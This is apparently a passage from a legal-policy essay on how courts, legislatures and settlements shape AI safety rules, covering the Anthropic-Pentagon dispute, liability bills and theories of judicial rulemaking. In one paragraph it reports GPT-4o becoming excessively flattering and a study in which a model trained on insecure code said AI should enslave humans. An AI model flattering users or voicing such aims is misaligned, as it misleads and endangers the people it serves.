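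*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, calls the request "moat-digging" and fears that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the biggest companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former antitrust officials also think existing law leaves enough room for safety work.

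The officials are probably right about sharing technical information. In 2014 the antitrust agencies reassured companies that they could share details of cyberattacks, and similar guidance could cover warnings about a model's dangerous behaviour. But that guidance wouldn't address the pace of development, which Amodei wants to limit. Agency guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have stopped these subscribers from suing, and only Congress can bar such suits.

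The four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI for going too fast, and a separate suit alleges that the same companies agreed to slow down.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 and later demanded that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 the department labelled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the labels in separate courts and got opposite results.

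In August a federal judge in California found that the first label was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". These judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude would interfere with military work.

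The appellate loss may have worsened Anthropic's position. Before it sued, no appeals court had held that a developer's safety restrictions could make it a supply chain risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Other developers that want military contracts now have a reason to offer models with fewer restrictions. Galanter would expect a repeat player to settle a case that risked an unfavorable precedent, but settling would probably have meant giving up the two limits Anthropic was suing to protect.

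On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government opposes a rehearing, as does a Trump-aligned think tank that quotes Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Florida's lawyers used the industry's warnings against OpenAI in the same way.

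### Asking the legislature to limit lawsuits

Legislators can change the law for every pending and future case at once. Some of their proposals would protect developers, and others would make them easier to sue:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Protects developers from suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their product for a client, if they publish technical documents | Introduced in the US Senate in June 2025; not enacted |
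| Illinois SB 3444 | Protects frontier developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish safety reports | Introduced in 2026 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Gives companies a defence against the state if they find a violation through their own testing | In force since January 2026 |
| Ten-year federal moratorium | Would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws | Passed by the House in May 2025; removed by the Senate, 99 to 1, that July |
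| AI LEAD Act | Would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025; not enacted |

Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the RISE Act, argued that a professional who understands a tool's limits should remain responsible for using it. The bill wouldn't protect a reckless developer. The Ohio man whose kidneys failed could still sue, because he asked the AI assistant himself. If his doctor had asked it, he could sue only the doctor, even if the developer had carelessly skipped its safety tests. Doctors and their insurers might then demand better products, but a small clinic can't inspect a model's training.

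OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. Supporters can argue that it replaces an uncertain threat of damages with safety reports that the public gets before any accident. But publishing a report doesn't make a model safe, and a merely careless developer would escape liability for the worst accidents. Damages are already a weak deterrent when a disaster would cost far more than the company is worth, but immunity would also remove much of a developer's reason to buy insurance, and an insurer might have demanded safeguards.

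A safe harbour gives a company a defence if it takes specified precautions. The Texas version rewards companies for looking for problems, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability makes them prefer not to know. It applies only to enforcement of the Texas statute, so it doesn't protect a company from a family's injury suit. California took a related approach with SB 813, enacted in 2026. Early drafts would have given developers a defence in injury suits if an approved private body had certified their model. Even without a formal defence, a jury could treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care. However, certifiers might compete for customers by lowering their standards.

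Damage caps have a longer history in medicine. In 1975, California capped what patients could recover for pain and suffering at $250,000 to keep doctors' insurance affordable. A similar cap for AI would make developers easier to insure. But it would hurt families suing chatbot companies most, because a 14-year-old has no wages to lose, so most of the damages are for grief and lost companionship. Lawyers who work for a share of the award might stop taking such cases.

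The White House called for pre-emption again in March 2026 in its National AI Legislative Framework, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links to the Colorado intervention. The White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Supporters have a good argument that a company trains a model once for the whole country and can't easily follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress would remove the states' rules before writing its own.

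Whether people can still sue developers depends largely on how Congress words the override. In the Cipollone family's tobacco case, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" about cigarette advertising covered some injury claims as well as statutes, because damages awards also regulate how companies behave. A bill that pre-empted state "requirements" for AI models could therefore end many of the families' suits without mentioning them, unless Congress expressly preserved common-law claims.

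## Whether courts can make good safety rules

Congress would have good reason to take AI cases away from the courts if judges made bad safety rules. Critics say that judges see unrepresentative cases, can't foresee the side effects of their orders, take too long and don't understand the technology. Each complaint is partly true, but most also apply to legislatures and agencies.

### A memorable case can make a bad rule

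Lawyers have traditionally thought it an advantage that judges make rules while deciding real disputes, because a judge can then see how a rule would work in practice. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), Schauer argued that real disputes may mislead a judge more than they help her. Her rule will govern many later cases, so she has to imagine those too. Psychologists have found that people judge a whole class by whichever example comes to mind most easily. Someone who has just lived through a hurricane, for instance, overestimates the chance of another. Schauer thought a judge would similarly take the dispute before her as typical, and that knowing about this bias would help her only a little. She also has to decide who wins, which tempts her to choose whichever rule gives the right result in that dispute.

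Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official had sued the newspaper over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement, and a local jury had awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court held that a public official can't win a libel suit without proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Without calling this rule wrong, Schauer doubted that the same justices would have chosen it if someone had simply asked them to write a libel rule. He also noted that no other country had adopted it in the following 40 years.

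Chatbot cases carry the same danger. A judge who has read Adam Raine's last messages might hold that a chatbot must end any conversation about suicide. That rule would also cut off a nurse asking about a patient, or an adult who has nobody else to talk to.

In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) applied Schauer's argument to early suits over generative AI. The photo agency Getty Images included in its complaint a picture of two footballers made by Stability AI's model, with an unnaturally bent leg and a blurred version of Getty's watermark. The watermark matters to Getty's trademark claim, but she worried that the ugly picture could also sway a judge on copyright, where it may be irrelevant. She also worried that *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a suit over a legal search engine that began before ChatGPT existed, might influence the law on chatbots just because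 it came first. Most of the suits she examined were in one federal district in California, and many of the plaintiffs were established authors or large companies. Injury claims now carry a similar risk, since a single California judge is handling a dozen of the ChatGPT cases.

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, measured how far the cases that reach judges differ from the harms people report. With two colleagues, they searched a government archive for federal court opinions issued between 2006 and April 2026 that mentioned AI in the first ten pages. They kept 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. After working out categories by hand, they had GPT-5 sort the remaining opinions, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 50. In 217 opinions AI was only a tool in the litigation, as when someone filed a document that a chatbot had written. The other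 342 covered these subjects:

| Subject | Opinions | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection, including misleading investors | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 11% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 6% |
| Competition | 18 | 5% |

The researchers compared these opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Discrimination made up about 15% of the incidents but only 6% of the 342 opinions. Another 26% were safety failures and limitations of AI systems, and the researchers found no clear counterpart for these among the court categories. They also looked for disputes over safety certification, which the law professor Ryan Calo had listed as a challenge for AI policy, and found none.

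The gap in discrimination cases is more convincing than the one in safety failures. The database sorts incidents by what went wrong and the courts sort disputes by legal claim, so a crash caused by faulty software could appear in the table under harmful conduct. The study also leaves out state courts, where most of the families suing over ChatGPT have filed, and cases that settled before a judge wrote anything. Still, a reader of the incident reports would not expect intellectual property to take up more of federal judges' time than any other AI dispute.

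Judges can limit the damage by writing narrow rulings, as Solow-Niederman recommends. The judge in *Thomson Reuters* did so in February 2025, when he rejected Ross's main defence but noted that the case did not involve generative AI. Solow-Niederman also suggests that more lawsuits, from a wider range of people, would make it harder for any one case to dominate. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin replied that Schauer was persuasive about the risks but perhaps too severe on the common law as a whole. A judge who has to compare her case with a dozen earlier ones considers more than one set of facts, but for AI she may not have that many earlier cases.

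Legislators react to memorable cases too. Rachlinski, who also responded to Schauer, mentions a 2005 statute about a single patient, Terri Schiavo, in which Congress said it was setting no precedent for future legislation. Megan Garcia's campaign over her son's death helped pass California's companion chatbot law. But legislators can hear from as many other people as they like before they vote, whereas a judge hears mainly from the two sides.

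### Orders with side effects

Even an unbiased judge would struggle with some problems. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, called these problems polycentric, or many-centred. In one of his examples, a wealthy woman named Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying who should get which. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the museums can't sensibly argue about one painting at a time. Fuller compared this to a spider's web. Pulling one strand changes the tension throughout the web, and pulling twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a different pattern of tension. Courts work by letting the people affected present evidence and arguments. In a polycentric problem, each possible order affects different people, so the judge can't know whom to hear until she has chosen an order.

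Fuller also gave a safety example, in which a court holds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a certain crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the railway now has to build underpasses along the whole line, which might kill more people than it saves. Suppose there are 500 crossings, and building each underpass kills 0.02 workers on average and saves 0.01 travellers. Building all of them would kill 10 workers and save 5 travellers, and the workers would have had no chance to tell the judge about this risk.

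An order to retrain a model is polycentric in the same way. Suppose a judge orders OpenAI to train ChatGPT to stop agreeing with deluded users. The same training might make it contradict users who are right, or treat lonely users more coldly, and none of these people would be parties to the case. Even developers find these effects hard to predict. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have contributed to the flattery when combined. The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans.

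Fuller accepted that almost every case is polycentric to some degree. He thought courts could cope if later judges felt free to revise a rule as its side effects appeared. Judges can also leave the details to the developer by awarding damages or by ordering a result, such as that the model pass a test on conversations with deluded users without getting worse at other things. An order to check a test environment's internet connections barely affects the model. Fuller's objection is therefore serious for an order about how to train a model, but not for most orders about age checks, record-keeping or laboratory security.

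A regulator writing a rule about training would have the same difficulty with side effects. But it can invite comments from anyone and amend a bad rule without waiting for somebody to sue.

### Delay

The copyright suits against AI companies show how slow courts can be. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, cites a count of 105. When he wrote in May, the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2023, had more than 1,300 docket entries (numbered filings and orders), and the trial court still seemed nowhere near a decision. The two sides had fought over training data and the records of millions of users' conversations, among other things. In the first months of 2026, the docket went from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, while Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion over roughly the same period.

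Wilf-Townsend argues that this delay makes some outcomes much less likely. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly as much in 2026 as Sweden or Argentina produces in a year. The law on training AI with copyrighted text is uncertain enough that a judge could write a plausible opinion either way, and few judges would choose the one that might wreck an industry that large. But delay doesn't always favour AI companies. A hospital may avoid a useful tool for years because nobody knows who would pay for its mistakes.

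The argument applies to some safety cases more than others. A ruling that developers must test medical advice would cost them money without ending their business, so a judge could still issue it in 2028. The nonprofits' request to freeze frontier development is much more vulnerable, because a freeze becomes more expensive as investment grows. In injury cases, the product may also become unavailable before the verdict, as the model Bowen Wan was using already has.

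Wilf-Townsend wants lawmakers to rely more on agencies, clear liability rules and independent auditors. He also wants faster procedures, and thinks judges should put more weight on speed. Some judges already work quickly. In the suit that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup decided whether training was fair use within ten months, and the judge in the ChatGPT stalking case acted within three days. But quick rulings like these don't bind other courts, and Anthropic settled before anyone could appeal Alsup's.

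### What judges and juries need to understand

Few judges or jurors know how a language model works. Yu and Hutson think this encourages plaintiffs to choose claims that don't require them to explain the system's inner workings.

Courts usually rely on experts hired by each side. In federal court, the judge must first check that an expert's methods are reliable, a duty the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). The jury then decides whom to believe, which is hard when two well-qualified experts disagree about something the jurors had never heard of before the trial.

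Judges can appoint their own experts, but only about one in five had ever done so when the federal courts' research centre surveyed trial judges in the early 1990s. The best-known attempt came in the litigation over silicone breast implants, which thousands of women blamed for diseases of the immune system. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to review the evidence, and two years later they reported no convincing link. Later reviews supported this finding, but Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, had already filed for bankruptcy in 1995. A similar panel on AI would have less evidence to review. The implant panel could read large studies of patients, but nobody has comparable data on how often chatbots cause delusions, let alone on the chance of losing control of a model.

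For long or technical tasks, a judge can appoint a special master, an outsider who might supervise access to a company's source code or check whether the company is obeying an order. In 1997 the trial judge in the Microsoft antitrust litigation gave a dispute about Windows to a law professor, Lawrence Lessig, but an appeals court ended the appointment because the judge had delegated too much of the decision. The final order of 2002 instead set up a committee of three software experts, at Microsoft's expense, to examine the source code and monitor compliance. Oversight was supposed to last five years but lasted more than eight, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce adequate technical documents. A similar committee could read OpenAI's safety tests, though a judge would still have to decide what the company must do.

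Courts can resolve many safety disputes without such help. Learned Hand held that a tugboat should carry a radio without needing to know how to build one. A jury can likewise decide whether Anthropic should have checked that its test environment was sealed, though it would struggle to decide how much testing a new model needs.

### The case for general rules

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that courts applying old rules usually govern new technology better than legislatures writing new ones. Libel law, for example, has never required a human author. In 1983, a court held a phone company liable for printing a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, a court can ask whether the developer designed the model badly, or left the accusation up after learning it was false.

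A Georgia court has already decided one such case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, under ordinary libel law. It rejected a man's claim over a false answer from ChatGPT because of the context, OpenAI's disclaimers and the lack of actual malice (Jamison and Chelle, 2026, *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*). The actual malice requirement comes from *Sullivan*, so a rule made to protect a newspaper during the civil rights movement now also protects chatbot developers. Dickinson would probably see this as proof that good rules last, and Schauer as an example of the problem he describes.

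General rules can also help when nobody can explain a machine's failure. Dickinson cites a 2013 ruling in the litigation over Toyotas that allegedly accelerated by themselves. The judge let the case continue even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify the precise software bug. Dickinson also describes a proposal by another law professor, Mihailis Diamantis, to call an AI system reasonable if it does less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and AI systems that perform the same task.

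Suppose that people do 80% of the driving and cause 4 crashes per million miles, while AI systems do the rest and cause 1. The average is

(0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 1) = 3.4,

so a system that causes 3 crashes is reasonable. Once AI systems do 80% of the driving, the average falls to

(0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.6,

and the same system is negligent. The standard becomes stricter as technology improves, without anyone having to amend it. But it requires a count of past harms, so it can't help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

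Dickinson argues that legislatures know too little about new technology, listen too much to the biggest companies and rarely repeal obsolete rules. In 1901 Minnesota required lift operators to have a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He is less persuasive about victims who can't prove that anyone was at fault. He suggests that they rely on private insurance, which makes sense for a car accident but not for a loss too large for anyone to insure.

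Another argument for lawsuits is that they uncover things regulators don't know. Solow-Niederman thinks they could force secretive AI companies to disclose how their systems work. Her own example shows how a company can avoid disclosure. When OpenAI tried to move *Walters* to federal court, the federal judge told it to identify the members of its corporate entities before he would accept the case. OpenAI dropped the attempt rather than answer.

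The car industry provides better evidence. In 2007 and again in 2010, the US road safety regulator decided not to open a formal investigation into General Motors cars whose airbags had failed to inflate. Brooke Melton died in one of the affected models in 2010, and her parents sued. Their expert discovered that GM had redesigned a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number, which had helped to hide the defect from GM's own investigators. GM settled with the family in 2013 and began recalling cars five months later. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Lawsuits will expose less about AI, though, if fear of being sued discourages developers from researching dangers.

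### What lawsuits cost, and what the alternatives have achieved

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, share Dickinson's dislike of AI-specific liability laws but trust courts much less. Their essay, which the free-market R Street Institute also published, says that American tort costs grew by 7% a year between 2016 and 2022 and that lawyers and administration consume 70 to 80 cents of every dollar. The second figure is probably too high, since even the US Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, has estimated that claimants receive about half the money. Even at that rate, lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people.

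They also object that companies can't predict how a court would divide the blame when one trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it to the public. A large developer can afford to wait years for an answer, but a small one may leave the market. They add that confidentiality agreements often keep useful information from litigation secret. GM's settlement with the Meltons was confidential, but GM still recalled the cars afterward.

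Frazier and Thierer would prefer disclosure rules that depend on how risky a system is, supervised trials of new products, standards written by industry, and a cheap way to settle common disputes. Courts would mainly punish serious misconduct and enforce existing standards. This might well work better than lawsuits alone, but most of it doesn't exist yet for AI. It is fairer to compare courts with what legislatures and agencies have actually done:

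| Rule-maker | Task | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court in Florida | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | 15 months, ending in a settlement |
| Federal court in New York | The *New York Times*'s copyright suit | More than two years without a decision by May 2026 |
| California legislature | Companion chatbot law | 9 months from introduction to signature |
| Colorado legislature | Law on algorithmic discrimination | Passed in 2024, replaced in 2026 before it took effect |
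| US workplace safety agency | An average safety or health standard, 1981–2010 | More than 7 years |

The last figure comes from the Government Accountability Office, which found the slowest of these standards took 19 years. Agencies have more technical staff than courts and can consult everyone affected, but that takes time, and companies can then sue to overturn the result. A willing legislature can be much faster, as California's was with chatbots, but legislators can guess wrong about where the technology is heading. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

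Courts do better when a legislature has already written a specific duty. California's chatbot law requires a procedure for suicidal users, so a judge doesn't have to invent that requirement from the facts of one boy's death. The state's law on frontier safety frameworks could also help with larger dangers, since a jury can decide whether a developer ran the tests it promised much more easily than which tests it should have chosen. Where no legislature has acted, a judge must still decide the case, and if she dismisses a family's suit because no law covers chatbots, she also makes a rule that the developer doesn't have to pay.

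## Whether courts displace elected bodies

A judge might write an excellent rule for AI developers without having the right to make it. Suppose California's Supreme Court held that every developer must test its models for help with cyberattacks before releasing them. Seven justices appointed by governors would have decided how much caution to require at the public's expense, although Californians elect a legislature to settle such questions. Even if the justices understood the technology perfectly, a voter who disagreed could object that she had no say in the decision.

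### The objection at full strength

Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor, gave the problem its usual name, the counter-majoritarian difficulty, in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). He wrote that when the Supreme Court strikes down a statute, it "thwarts the will of representatives of the actual people of the here and now" (quoted in The American Prospect, 2005). Bickel knew that legislatures represent majority opinion imperfectly, but he didn't think this removed the difficulty. He still wanted judges to keep the power to strike down statutes. He thought they could defend lasting principles that politicians neglect, so long as they used doctrines such as standing and ripeness to stay out of many disputes.

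Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, goes further and argues that in a healthy democracy judges should not have the final say over legislation at all. He makes four assumptions about the society he has in mind:

1. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote for the legislature.
2. Its courts also work reasonably well, but they do not represent the voters.
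3. Most citizens and officials take individual and minority rights seriously.
4. They disagree in good faith about what those rights require.

People in this society need some way to settle their disagreements, and Waldron sees no reason to think that judges would protect rights better than legislators. Judges spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of legal texts, while legislators can argue about the moral question itself, as British members of Parliament did over abortion and the death penalty in the 1960s. Judges also disagree with one another and settle the matter by majority vote. When five justices outvote four, millions of citizens have no part in the decision, which Waldron calls "a rather insulting form of disenfranchisement".

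Bickel and Waldron were writing about judges who overturn statutes. In *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), the economist W. Kip Viscusi makes a similar complaint about suits for damages. He objects to lawyers using the threat of a huge judgment to make a company accept negotiated rules, which get less public input than a regulator's rules would.

The 1998 tobacco settlement is his main example. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, put its tax-like payments at 33 cents a pack, or 40 cents including the four states that settled separately. The companies and a small group of attorneys general negotiated the settlement in secret, and no state legislature ratified it. Nobody in the talks represented smokers. Companies that entered the market later had to pay at the same rate, although they could not have taken part in the industry's past deception. Viscusi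 and Hersch add that such deals can only raise taxes.

Alabama refused to sue the tobacco companies. William Pryor, then its deputy attorney general, advised that if the state wanted to tax tobacco more heavily, "the Legislature, not the judiciary, should do so". Alabama joined the settlement anyway. Its smokers would probably pay higher cigarette prices whether or not the state took a share of the money.

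OpenAI could reach a similar deal with the eight states that sued it in October 2026, and that deal might decide how ChatGPT treats users in all fifty states without any legislator voting on it. Andrew Morriss, a law professor, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that this is worse than ordinary politics, because voters can at least remove lawmakers whose votes they dislike. Some people on the left agree. Robert Reich, President Clinton's former labor secretary, announced in 1999 that an era of regulation through litigation was beginning, but a speaker at a Manhattan Institute panel reported that Reich later called government litigation a threat to democracy.

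### What a legislature can take back

Waldron limits his argument to courts that override legislation. He accepts, for example, that judges may make officials obey the law. A judge who decides that a chatbot is a product usually overrides no legislation, because no legislature has decided the question. Legislators who dislike her answer can replace it. In 1995 a New York trial judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libellous post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 within nine months, in part to reverse that ruling.

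Bickel's difficulty is therefore a stronger objection to some of the developers' suits than to the families'. If xAI had won its free-speech challenge to Colorado's AI law, neither the state's legislature nor Congress could have restored the law with an ordinary statute. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

A developer could justify such a suit with the reply to Waldron in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon, 2008). Fallon thinks that if violating a right is worse than protecting it too much, legislatures and courts should both be able to veto a law. Suppose legislators miss 20% of the proposals that would violate rights, and judges miss 30%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of those proposals survive. But the second veto also blocks some good laws. That may be acceptable when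 the government wants to punish dissidents. It is much harder to accept for a law meant to prevent a catastrophe, because striking it down by mistake leaves the people it would have protected at risk.

#### Gridlock

The power to override a court ruling matters little if legislators can't agree on a bill. A bill in Congress usually needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. If each of these approvals had an independent 50% chance, the bill would pass one time in eight, and a bad ruling would survive the other seven. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge found in 2014 that Congress had overridden the Supreme Court's readings of statutes far less often since 1998.

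This weakens the reply to Bickel, but it isn't a reason to rule for the developer, because gridlock would preserve a ruling that developers owe no duty of care just as well as a ruling that they owe one.

State legislatures, which control most tort law, deadlock less often than Congress. In most states one party controls the governor's office and both legislative chambers. Colorado replaced its AI law five weeks after xAI sued. However, a state legislature's decision isn't always final. Illinois capped damages for pain and suffering in medical cases, but the state's Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2010. Voters outside California also have no say over its tort law, so if a California ruling changes a product they use, only Congress can help them.

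#### Lobbying

Some groups can get a legislature to override the courts much more easily than others. Gun makers got an override from Congress in 2005, but smokers who kept losing in court had little hope of one. Luff (2015), in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, argues that the courts could avoid barriers that stopped other institutions from regulating tobacco, and were better at bringing out technical information. Luff also points out that Congress had specifically exempted tobacco from several health statutes and was subsidising tobacco farmers. Plaintiffs sent to the legislature would therefore have had no realistic chance of a remedy.

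AI companies and their investors also spend money on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on frontier AI safety. But such spending doesn't always succeed, as New York enacted a version of his bill.

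In 2002, the law professor Einer Elhauge argued that when judges can't tell what legislators would want from an unclear statute, they should sometimes choose the reading that burdens the group best able to get the legislature's attention. If the judges have guessed wrong, that group can get the legislature to correct the mistake. The same reasoning applies to tort law. If California's courts held that developers owe users a duty of care, the developers' lobbyists would quickly ask the legislature for a more favorable rule. A few dozen bereaved families would have to persuade the legislature by themselves if the courts held that developers owe no such duty.

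Elhauge's approach seems the best answer to gridlock because it makes a legislative override more likely instead of just assuming that one is possible. But the legislature may overcorrect, as Congress did when it protected gun makers from lawsuits by individual victims as well as by cities.

Viscusi's complaint is harder to answer, because a settlement isn't a legal rule that a legislature can rewrite. State legislatures did vote on part of the tobacco deal, but only afterwards and under financial pressure. Viscusi and Hersch explain that to share in the revenue, a state had to pass a statute charging new cigarette companies.

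### Who gets heard in court

The other defences of lawsuits concern people whom legislatures ignore. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that judges should overrule elected bodies when the political process has broken down. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes two kinds of breakdown from Ely's book. In the first, people in power change the rules to stay there, for instance by making it hard for their opponents to vote. In the second, everyone can vote, but a hostile majority keeps disregarding a minority's interests. Ely was developing a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case that suggested closer scrutiny of laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities".

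Katyal thinks AI systems create similar dangers for minorities. She describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities, whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor started using a secret algorithm. A federal court found that the process carried an unacceptable risk of arbitrary decisions. Ely's theory fits the woman's case because people in her position are few and have little political influence.

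Ely's argument suits the main AI safety plaintiffs less well. Teenagers can't vote, but their parents can, and politicians of both parties compete to protect children from chatbots. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe include nearly everyone, so they are not a minority. The argument best fits foreigners and people not yet born, who have no vote. Voters are at a different disadvantage because each of them thinks about AI policy only occasionally, while the companies work on it every day. Neil Komesar, who compares how legislatures, markets and courts fail, has pointed out that this disadvantage also exists in court, because people with little at stake rarely sue.

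Waldron accepts that prejudice against an isolated minority can justify judicial review, provided the judges don't share that prejudice. He also mentions speculation that American legislators act irresponsibly because they expect the courts to correct them, though he doesn't know how far this is true.

#### Lawsuits as a prompt

Courts may also push a legislature to act. Solow-Niederman thinks AI suits can show policymakers concrete harms, and that suing may be the only practical option when politicians are deadlocked. Viscusi and Hersch dislike the tobacco settlement, but they trace the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes to Congress's failed attempts to settle the states' suits.

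A lawsuit can get legislators' attention, but it can't control what they do next. Taylor, in *Guns and Tobacco*, notes that Smith & Wesson agreed in its settlement to safety measures that had stalled in Congress. Five years later, Congress responded to the gun suits by giving the industry immunity. This was not a failure of democracy, since elected representatives had the final word, although the cities that sued wanted a different outcome.

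#### Juries

Tocqueville regarded the American jury as a political institution because it puts ordinary citizens in charge of part of the government. Jurors decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and a company cannot spend years cultivating them as it can with legislators. They also hear evidence for days or weeks, which few voters do.

But fewer than one in a hundred federal civil cases reach a jury trial, and a jury in Los Angeles doesn't represent people in Ohio. Juries also have the least power where the policy stakes are highest. They usually decide whether a defendant is liable and how much it must pay, while a judge alone decides whether to grant an injunction. A court could therefore give the eight states their limit on self-improving models without any juror approving it.

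#### Elected attorneys general and judges

Voters in 43 states elect the attorney general, and in 38 they elect the justices of the state's highest court or vote on whether to keep them. They sometimes vote justices out. Iowans removed three in 2010, the year after their court allowed same-sex marriage.

Waldron doubts that elections make judges representative, because even elected judges don't conduct their business as legislators do. He is right that a judge should not decide a case by what her voters want. Elections also give defendants a way to influence the court. After a jury ordered the Massey coal company to pay $50 million, its chief executive spent $3 million to help elect a new justice to West Virginia's highest court. The justice then voted to overturn the verdict. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the justice should have withdrawn from the case.

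Attorneys general have a better claim to speak for the public, since they campaign on what they intend to do. The eight states sued OpenAI three weeks before the November 2026 elections, and even if they did so to win votes, seeking votes is how elected officials stay accountable. The harder problem is that the suits also affect people outside the states that elected these officials. Kansans can vote Kris Kobach out if they dislike his suit, but a user in Oregon can't, even if it changes her version of ChatGPT. Elected officials in the same state can also disagree about what the public wants. During the tobacco litigation, according to Viscusi and Hersch, the Massachusetts attorney general's actions conflicted with the governor's views.

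#### The lawyers nobody elected

Private lawyers and funders decide which AI cases to bring, and their choice of facts can shape the resulting rule, but voters didn't elect them. The threat of ruinous legal fees may also lead a company to settle a case it would have won. Taylor quotes John Coale, a private lawyer who was suing gun makers for several cities, as saying, "The legal fees alone are enough to bankrupt the industry." Outsiders often can't find out who is paying for a suit, because most courts don't routinely require plaintiffs to name their funders.

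Defenders of strategic litigation can reply that legislators also depend on unelected donors and lobbyists, who sometimes draft the bills. They can add that a lawyer only proposes a rule, and a judge still has to accept it. This is a good answer when a case ends in a judgment, but it fails when a case settles, because then the lawyers and the company write the terms themselves.

Critics have suggested some simple remedies. The Mercatus Center's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Televangelists* proposes that governments publish draft settlements and legal fees, and that legislatures decide how to spend the settlement money. Viscusi's book recommends competitive bidding when governments hire private lawyers. Federal law already requires the Justice Department to publish proposed antitrust settlements and take comments for 60 days. If the attorneys general did the same with a draft OpenAI settlement,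 parents, doctors and users could object before it took effect. That would address much of Viscusi's complaint about secrecy, though legislators still wouldn't have voted on the terms.

It also matters who would decide if the courts stayed out. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that without workable public regulation, private companies will govern AI through their own bodies, such as the "Supreme Court" that Facebook created to review its moderation decisions. OpenAI's employees, who are also unelected, wrote the rules for how ChatGPT handles medical questions. A judge should respect a legislature's considered choice to leave companies free, but she takes much less away from voters when she answers a question the legislature has not addressed.

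### Three climate cases

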